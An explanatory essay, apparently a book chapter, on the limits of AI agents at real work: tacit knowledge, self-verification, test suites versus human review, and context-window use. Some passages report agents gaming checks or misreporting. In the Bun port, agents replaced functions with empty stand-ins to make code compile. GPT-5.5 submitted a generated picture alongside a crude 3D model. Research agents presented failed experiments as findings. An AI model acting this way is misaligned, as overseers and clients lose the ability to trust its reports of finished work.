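Software projects contain a lot of unwritten knowledge, and a randomised trial gives some idea of how much it matters. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

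The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they spent on each, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

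The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was unwritten knowledge of the code. Programmers said the AI put changes in the wrong place, as a new contributor might. One said he knew what data the program would handle, and therefore which odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions, but that this was very hard to convey to the model. The other four causes were too much optimism about AI, the programmers' great familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, and the unreliability of the AI's output, with programmers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

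The trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from unwritten knowledge. The evidence for that cause is what programmers said, and the study was too small to separate the five possible causes. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task programmers knew best, as one would expect if they had knowledge the AI lacked. But experts are also fast at familiar work, which leaves less time for any assistant to save. The trial measured people working with AI, so it isn't direct evidence about agents working alone, and it didn't vary how long the models thought.

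### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point towards a speed-up.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
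| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable guide to the current effect. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, since METR thinks AI likely helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. But the sample had also changed. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI would have saved the most time were therefore often missing, so METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

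The new programmers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and younger. If unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped more on these projects than on the older ones. The estimates suggest it helped less, but the intervals overlap and only ten programmers returned, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work.

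### Whether search and file access close the gap

One could object that "unwritten" knowledge is often written down somewhere the agent hasn't looked. Somebody probably announced the merger in an email, and an agent with access to the company's mail and meeting transcripts could find it. In the first METR trial, Cursor found a helper function that one programmer hadn't known was in his own project. The more an organisation writes down and lets its agents read, the less local knowledge they will lack.

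The objection has limits. In the same trial, Cursor's agent could search the project's files, run commands and ask the programmer for details, yet programmers still complained that it lacked important background. It could read the files without learning why a particular line mattered. The trial used early-2025 models, however, and newer ones may infer more from the same code.

An agent also has to suspect that it lacks information before it will search for it. ezyang points out in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that a senior engineer in a new job would begin by reading documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. Someone could write all the background into the agent's instructions, but would have to do so again for every project. The agent could collect the background itself, but some of it would come only from conversations with staff. If models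 became capable of continual learning, the agent could also learn on the job, but some lessons would still take time, such as what happens when a feature reaches its users.

Search largely solves the problem for public facts, and access to private records largely solves it for private ones, provided the agent knows what to ask for. Neither is enough for knowledge that exists only in people's heads. The projects in the Remote Labor Index came with the files they needed, so missing local knowledge can explain few of the agents' failures there. An employee's work inside a company depends on such knowledge far more.

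## Checking its own work

Even an agent that has all the facts it needs will make mistakes, and more reasoning helps only if something catches them. For instance, an agent adding up the quarter's sales may subtract the same refunds twice. It can fix the error in seconds if it notices, but otherwise it may go on to reason carefully about why sales fell and base its whole explanation on a wrong number.

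### What a checker can add

A verifier can judge finished work, not just answers in training. Researchers call the system that produces the work the generator, and one model can do both jobs. The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how well a system produces good work and how well it recognises it. Recognising good work is often easier. For example, a sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result, while the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. But the evaluators could compare each result with the professional's version, and an agent on a new job has no finished example to check against.

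When recognising good work is easier than producing it, an agent can write several drafts and hand in the one that passes its check. How much this helps depends on the checker's mistakes. Suppose that 30% of an agent's drafts are right, and that its checker accepts 90% of the right drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27 | 21 | 48 |
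| Rejected | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| All drafts | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 48 drafts the checker accepts, 27 are right, or 56%. The agent can retry until the checker accepts a draft, which takes about two drafts on average, but this doesn't make the accepted draft more likely to be right, because each new draft has the same chances as the last.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give the general rule. With unlimited retries, the share of correct results approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted drafts that are right. If *p* is the share of drafts that are right, *a* the share of right drafts that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong drafts that it accepts, then

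precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Lu and colleagues call the difference between the precision and *p* the verifier gain, which is 26 percentage points in the example. They had 12 models check one another's answers, with up to ten attempts at each question, and the formula predicted the actual improvement well.

In the example, accepting wrong drafts lowers the result much more than rejecting right ones. A checker that accepted every right draft would raise the result only from 56% to 59%, while one that accepted 5% of the wrong drafts instead of 30% would raise it to 89%. With the original checker, a generator that doubled the share of right drafts to 60% would raise the result to 82%. If the checker never accepted a wrong draft, the agent could retry until it got a correct answer, provided that it sometimes produced one. The programming Olympiad's graders served as such a checker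 for o1 when it could submit 10,000 programs per problem.

The 56% also assumes that each new draft has an independent 30% chance of being right, but real mistakes tend to recur. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 30% of its jobs and always fails on the rest. If it retries every job until the checker accepts a draft, the checker will eventually accept a wrong draft on each of the other jobs, and the final success rate will still be 30%. Retrying would do harm here because it would replace rejections, which a person might have looked into, with wrong acceptances.

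### From self-correction prompts to reasoning models

The cheapest way to check a model's draft is to have the same model review it. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether language models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the models often failed to improve and sometimes did worse, while reliable outside feedback did help. *AhaPro* (2026) describes a related experiment by Tyen and colleagues, in which models made better corrections when they were told where the error was. So the models could fix some mistakes that they had trouble finding.

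Those models predate o1, and reinforcement learning has since trained newer ones to check their work routinely. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

More frequent checking catches some kinds of error better than others. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares corrections that followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, with corrections that came from doubt alone. Small reasoning models regularly made both kinds, whereas ordinary models rarely made the second. But visible problems were still the main trigger for recovery, so when the reasoning went wrong without contradicting itself, often nothing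 prompted the model to correct it.

Asking a model separately to review its answer can lower accuracy. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models without extended thinking reviewed their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. Successful reviews mostly caught wrong formulas, calculation slips and conceptual errors. Reviews did the most harm on easy questions, where most first answers were already right and changing them could only make them worse.

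More recent tests are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. Taking the models together, revision improved results on every test, but by very different amounts. The largest gains came on SAT, a kind of puzzle where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors there. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The table gives the share of all answers that two of the models corrected or spoiled.

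| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5: corrected | Claude Haiku 4.5: spoiled | Gemini Pro: corrected | Gemini Pro: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT formulas | 17.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert-level exam questions | 11.0% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

The Gemini columns combine two versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam questions and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the rest. On the exam questions, Gemini's revisions switched about a fifth of its answers between right and wrong, but its overall score rose by barely one percentage point. Stav and colleagues also used two other models to rate how easily someone could check each kind of hard reasoning problem. Revision tended to help more when the answers were easier to check. They didn't compare revision with answering the question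 again, so some of the gain may come from making a second attempt rather than finding errors in the first.

### Errors that author and checker share

Stronger models are not necessarily better at checking their own work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. One likely reason is that a strong model avoids the easy mistakes, and those it still makes come from a deeper misunderstanding that persists when it rechecks its answer.

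Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 37 openly available models on nine sets of questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of a different family. The more accurate a model was, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers. Reasoning training made models better at improving other families' answers but reduced their gains from checking their own. Those gains may have fallen partly because reasoning models already check while they work, which leaves less for a second check to find. But gains were also smaller when the checking model and the model it checked gave more similar answers, so shared mistakes probably matter too.

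The sales report shows how an error can survive repeated checking. Suppose the agent converts the German sales at last quarter's exchange rate. If it reviews the calculation with the same rate, it gets the same total, which looks like confirmation. A copy of the model that reads the same notes will probably repeat the mistake. Looking up the rate again or comparing the total with the finance department's ledger might reveal the error.

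*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends another attempt only when an outside observation has changed the evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. By this standard, a second model's opinion on the same material adds no evidence. The rule is somewhat too strict, since Lu and colleagues show that a model from another family can catch errors without new information. But it does fit factual mistakes, which rereading cannot settle. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) attributes 22% of the failed self-corrections in its analysis to factual inaccuracy and recommends checking facts against outside sources.

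### A critic and a judge for freelance work

The Remote Labor Index used AI models as verifiers in two ways in July 2026, with differing success. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own results and rarely examined them critically, so the July set-up included a second agent that opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief as a demanding client might. Revisions continued until the second agent approved the work or the money ran out.

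The Center for AI Safety reports that using a separate critic improved the results and allowed a larger budget to produce better work, but the Center gives no figure for the improvement. The critic had an advantage over an agent rereading its own draft because it didn't carry over the worker's reasons for thinking the job was finished, and because it looked at the finished files.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated judge. This agent opened the AI's result and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's result. The Center adjusted the judge so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

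| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that humans accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge accepted all 15 that the humans did, it also accepted 28 bad ones, so about two-thirds of its acceptances were wrong. Those 28 are only an eighth of the 225 projects that the humans rejected. When good work is rare, a checker can reject most of the bad work and still be wrong about most of what it accepts.

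The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's weakness at using software. To judge a building design, an agent has to open the model in the right program and look at it from several sides, which agents still do poorly. GPT-5.5 once handed in a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. A judge that looked only at the picture would not notice that it didn't come from the model. Newer agents may also be better at making bad work look good, which would explain why the judge overrated them so much more than the earlier agents the Center had used to adjust it.

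The judge ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it is still useful for comparisons. A critic can also help without knowing how high a client's standard is, because it can list specific faults for the worker to fix. Problems arise when the critic's approval is used to decide that a job is finished.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Programming has better verifiers than most kinds of work. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Its results are the same each time and don't depend on how convincing the code looks, but it checks only what somebody thought to test.

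METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review of an AI agent's code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR ran the original programmers' tests on the results without showing them to the agent. The agent passed in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the projects could use none of them without substantial extra work.

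Only four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three were poorly documented, three broke formatting rules, and one was missing part of what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such code acceptable. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent had done a lot of useful work without finishing the job. These figures come from a few attempts, and METR's staff, not the projects' own programmers, judged the code.

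A larger study in March 2026 avoided the second weakness. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes by AI agents. The changes were solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automatic tests, and nearly all had passed those tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and METR told them not to require new tests.

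Maintainers also disagree with each other. When METR showed them human changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore expressed the agents' approval rates as a percentage of this human rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

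The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after comments from reviewers. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standard. But an agent that stops once the tests pass would often stop too early.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

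### Research with a critic that agents could not satisfy

Finding a fault does not help if the agent can't repair it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 at an extra-high reasoning setting and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

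The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one fault in their scaffold that they needed human help with. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also caught some of their own mistakes. When one agent got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

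The graders nonetheless clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they then presented the failures as findings. One grader objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed.

A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' work, seeing only the finished paper and a review form, and never recommended acceptance in at least 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, including that the examples were hand-picked. But it listed the serious problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to one lenient AI reviewing tool that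 had recommended acceptance.

So the critic recognised weaknesses that the generator couldn't overcome, at least with this scaffold. More thinking time probably wouldn't have solved the problem, since both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one or rejected any paper it was given.

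### Moving Bun to another programming language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes a much larger job that succeeded. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and most of it, about 535,000 lines, was in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to rewrite it in Rust. The work took 11 days in May and would have cost about $165,000 at the usual prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

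Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But outsiders can check some of it. Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found signs that his own copy already contained the new version of Bun.

Bun already had an unusually good verifier in its test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run unchanged on both the old program and the new one. On one system they made almost 1.4 million checks. After the first full run, 972 test files were failing, and the agents brought this down to 23 in two days. Each failure produced an error message that helped an agent find the fault. The tests also determined when the job was ready to merge, and Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

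The agents could not run any tests until they had translated 1,448 files and fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice.

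Sumner also had to watch the process closely. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them. The agents stopped doing this after he changed the reviewers' instructions. For most of the 11 days he read outputs, looked for problems and adjusted the agents' workflow.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults that the test suite missed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran it, but Rust left it out of the version that users receive, so a feature for web developers stopped working there, though it still worked in the developers' own test version. Users of the new Bun have since helped find what the tests didn't cover, and the team has fixed all 19 faults.

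The port is strong evidence that agents can do very large jobs when checking is easy and detailed. It is weaker evidence for autonomy, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and people had spent years on the tests. Sumner didn't try the port without the tests, so nobody knows how much of its success was due to them. But without them it would have been very hard to know when a million new lines of code were good enough to use. In the sales report, one total can be checked against the finance department's ledger, but there is nothing similar for the commentary or for the choice of what the board should see.

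### Whether training on checkable work carries over

Reasoning models learned largely from tasks that a program could grade. If the habits they acquired also improve their work on tasks that no program can grade, the shortage of good verifiers will matter less as models advance. Otherwise, models will keep doing best at whatever is easiest to score.

Some evidence suggests that gains from training on checkable tasks transfer to work that is harder to check. In the 2025 comparison, METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and code quality, which the tests didn't measure. In the 2026 study, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure either. Results also rose sharply on the Remote Labor Index, which includes design and video work that has no answer key. These results don't isolate the effect of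 training on checkable tasks, because developers also use human ratings and other training data and don't publish the full mixture.

The same studies suggest that transfer may be slow. Maintainers' approval rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference becomes much smaller and very uncertain when only the models that were best at their release are compared.

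A model could also act as the judge during training, so that documentation or a research paper can earn a reward just as a correct arithmetic answer does. METR suggests that if such judges work well, the gap between tests and full review may not be a lasting obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues also think a reliable judge of research could bring quick progress through reinforcement learning.

An unreliable judge could make matters worse, because a judge that accepts an attractive picture in place of a finished 3D model would teach agents to produce such pictures. The judge for the Remote Labor Index was good at ranking, and training can use a ranking of drafts without knowing whether any of them is good enough. But the Center for AI Safety reports how well the judge ranked agents by their average results, whereas training would need it to rank several attempts at the same project. That is harder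 when all the attempts look finished and their faults appear only when somebody opens the files.

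## Keeping track over a long task

An agent that checks its work well still has to remember what it found. On a job that lasts for hours, it may settle a question early, lose the answer, and later do something that contradicts it. Reasoning can help an agent organise a long job, but it is also text, and it takes up space in the context window that the instructions and files need too.

### How a session fills up

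At every step, the model works from its context window, which holds the instructions, the results of the tools it has used, and whatever earlier reasoning the scaffold has kept. Its only other record of the session is any files it has saved.

Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly sales report has a window of 200,000 tokens. The brief and the descriptions of its tools take up 10,000. The orders, the refunds spreadsheet and the German file take up 130,000 once the agent has read them, which leaves 60,000. If the agent writes 2,400 tokens of reasoning at each step and nothing else is added, the remaining space lasts for 25 steps. If it writes twice as much at each step, the space runs out during the thirteenth step.

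When the window is nearly full, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so the agent can keep working. Suppose the agent found two versions of the refunds spreadsheet and chose the second because the first listed one customer's refunds twice. The summary records that the agent subtracted the refunds, but not which version it used or why. Two hours later, the director asks for a table of refunds by customer, and the agent opens the first version, with nothing in its window to indicate that this is a mistake.

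A scaffold can also save space by deleting the model's reasoning and keeping only its actions and their results. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this method, along with compaction and the removal of old tool results. But the reason for a decision is often written only in the reasoning. Other scaffolds keep the reasoning, including the one GPT-6 Astra used to get the higher of its two scores on ARC Prize's interactive puzzles.

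An agent can therefore lose track of a job because the job needs more text than the context window holds, or because the model uses the text badly even when it fits. If the work continues beyond one window, the agent may also need information that did not carry over to the next.

Nominal context windows have grown quickly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) notes that Google introduced a window of one million tokens in early 2024, and that Meta later advertised ten million for Llama 4. In practice, agents often work with less. For ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which has agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, the testers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a million tokens before compaction, but gave GPT-5.5 only 256,000, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 200,000 each.

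### How well models use a full window

Testing whether length itself worsens a model's performance requires keeping the question the same and changing only the amount of text around it. Chroma did this with 18 models in July 2025. Chroma develops document retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code so others could repeat the tests.

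One of them used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The model received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the full history and asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It answered that the dates weren't there, although they were.

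Thinking raised the scores on both versions, but a gap remained even when the latest models used their full reasoning. So thinking helps a model work with a long text, but the length still hurts its performance.

Irrelevant text lowered accuracy more when it resembled the answer. In another of Chroma's tests, the model had to find the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. Adding just one sentence about advice from a college professor, or about the classmate's worst advice, lowered accuracy. Four such sentences lowered it further, and the effect grew as the text got longer. An office agent's context window is full of near-matches, such as last quarter's report and an earlier draft of the current one.

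The evidence is mixed for the common explanation that early material fades from the model's attention. Chroma put the sentence that models had to find at 11 different positions and saw no notable difference between them. But when models had to copy a long row of identical words containing one odd word, they did best if the odd word came near the beginning. The models' output also grew longer in that test, and Chroma points out that this output becomes part of the input for everything that follows. A chain of thought becomes input in the same way.

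The way models read offers a partial explanation. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token *i* a relevance score *s*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose exp(*s*) is 1,000 for the one token that matters and 1 for all the others. That token gets half the weight when there are 1,000 others, but only about 1% when there are 100,000. Real models compute many such sets of weights and can make the gaps between scores much larger, so the important token doesn't always lose this much weight. But the more tokens there are, the larger the gap has to be, and it is smaller when other passages look similar. Chroma itself offers no definite explanation for the decline.

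NoLiMa, another test from 2025, makes the relevant passage hard to recognise by avoiding words that appear in the question. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Of 12 models whose developers claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, ten scored less than half their short-text result when the text was 32,000 tokens long. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

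Small models still do worse as the text gets longer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. Adjusting how the model handles word positions raised the 32,000-token score to 29.1%. The text was the same, so at least some of the failure came from how the model processed it.

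The largest models have become much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's scores on a test called MRCR. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several similar requests, such as for poems on one subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight similar requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. These are the developer's own measurements, but they suggest that plain retrieval from a long text is close to solved for the best model.

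Many jobs require more than retrieval. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to search a word list about 128,000 tokens long for sequences such as five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did quite well on several of the basic versions. Their accuracy fell sharply when the list also contained decoys, such as five words in order except for one swapped pair. In a related task, most models did much worse when asked for every matching sequence than when asked for any one, although the list contained only one. Opus 4.6 did better, for reasons that are unclear.

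The models could usually write no more than 16,000 tokens, so they couldn't work through the whole list in writing, as a careful person might. An agent with tools could write a short program that would solve the puzzle at once. But no program can decide whether anything in 50 emails affects the sales figures, so the agent has to read them itself.

### When an agent has more to read

An agent also has to find the material itself, and what it finds affects what it does next. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same office tasks in increasingly large surroundings. In one task, the agent collects the dates of a student's final exams from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. They can add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages without changing the instructions. They measure the size of the surroundings by the number of tokens an agent would have to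 read to see everything relevant to the task. A script checks whether the final result is right. Each percentage in the table comes from 75 attempts, five versions of each of 15 tasks.

| Tokens to read | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 96,000 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
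| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash has a context window of more than a million tokens, so even the largest environments would fit easily, yet it failed more than four times in five. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and its performance declined partly because it ran out of room. When the text overflowed, the scaffold cut off the oldest part, and the agent had to call the same tools again to recover what it had lost.

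This comparison isolates the effect of text length less well than Chroma's, because a student with more courses also has more exams to enter. A person would make more mistakes on the longer job too. But the agents also changed their behaviour. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, they mostly stopped reading more, although there was more to read. They also forgot earlier instructions and slightly altered facts when copying them.

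*LOCA-bench* dates from February 2026, and newer models would probably score higher, but the same habits appear in other work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when those tasks came inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. In long sessions, programming agents reread files, repeated commands that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the window further.

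If a long context were the main cause of these failures, keeping it short should help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this and found that agents did worse with a limited context. It concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text, which would suggest that the failures come from mistakes that build up along the way. Long contexts could still do some harm, though, because cutting the text removes useful information as well as clutter, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of a shorter context.

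*EdgeBench* also found that keeping more text in context helped. After two hours, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. After 12 hours, the gap was 4.4 points. Both versions could save files and notes, but these did not fully make up for the smaller window.

Trials in which an agent runs a business last longer still, but their failures are harder to explain. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a real vending machine and, according to AISI, did not make a profit. Forgotten orders could explain that, but so could bad prices. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 ran its simulated business best below maximum effort. This may be because longer reasoning crowds the context window over a long run, but a score for the whole business can't show whether that happened.

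### What survives after the window closes

OpenAI says that when its coding agent, Codex, compacted its context, each summary used to risk leaving out details about why a repair had failed or how a part of the program behaved. In a long session, the agent summarises its own summaries, so a detail lasts only if every round keeps it. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that it remains after seven compactions is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

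With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method, in which the model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so it doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into one summary. It can also search the earlier windows, including messages and tool results missing from its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

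Search matters because an agent taking notes can't predict everything it will need later. In the sales report, the agent may not write down which refunds file it used. With the new method, it could search the earlier window for "refunds" and find the comparison of the two versions. It would still need a reason to search. If the search returned several drafts of the report, the agent would also have to choose between similar passages, which models did badly in Chroma's tests.

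OpenAI's announcement explains the feature but doesn't compare results with and without it. Tests of other memory systems have had mixed results. *AgentLongBench* (2026) compared a model that kept its whole history in the context window with versions that had a memory system added. The plain model did better at most lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew. Standard retrieval, which looks up passages that seem relevant to the current question, scored considerably lower, though its scores stayed steady. OpenAI's method may do better because the model writes its own notes and decides when to search, whereas these systems stored and selected material for it.

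Zeng and colleagues had more success managing the context window. Several methods substantially improved the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in environments of 128,000 tokens, and the leading models generally gained more from them than open ones. One of the most useful was letting the agent write a small program that calls the tools and processes the results. If the agent needs the quarter's total, the program can add up 20,000 orders and return one number, so the orders never enter the window.

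This helps when the agent knows in advance what to extract, but an agent that sees only the total will not notice that one region's orders stopped in August.

### Learning the job by doing it

Even a perfect record of one session would not make an agent better at next quarter's report. An employee who prepares the report every quarter learns which figures the board questions and which colleague sends files late. In AI, this kind of lasting improvement from experience on the job, beyond what fits in the context window, is usually called continual learning. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns has to stay in its context window or its files.

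In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that capable models do so little paid work largely because they can't learn on the job as people do. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks this misses what makes people valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training program for every small judgment in every workplace. A person can learn to make such a judgment from a few corrections.

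Patel also argues from what AI companies spend money on. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, so the companies must expect them to keep learning poorly. He considers the objection that teaching a common skill once, in training, may be cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for the many skills specific to one company. That is reasonable, but it weakens his inference from the companies' spending, since training models to use Excel would make sense even if they learned well at work.

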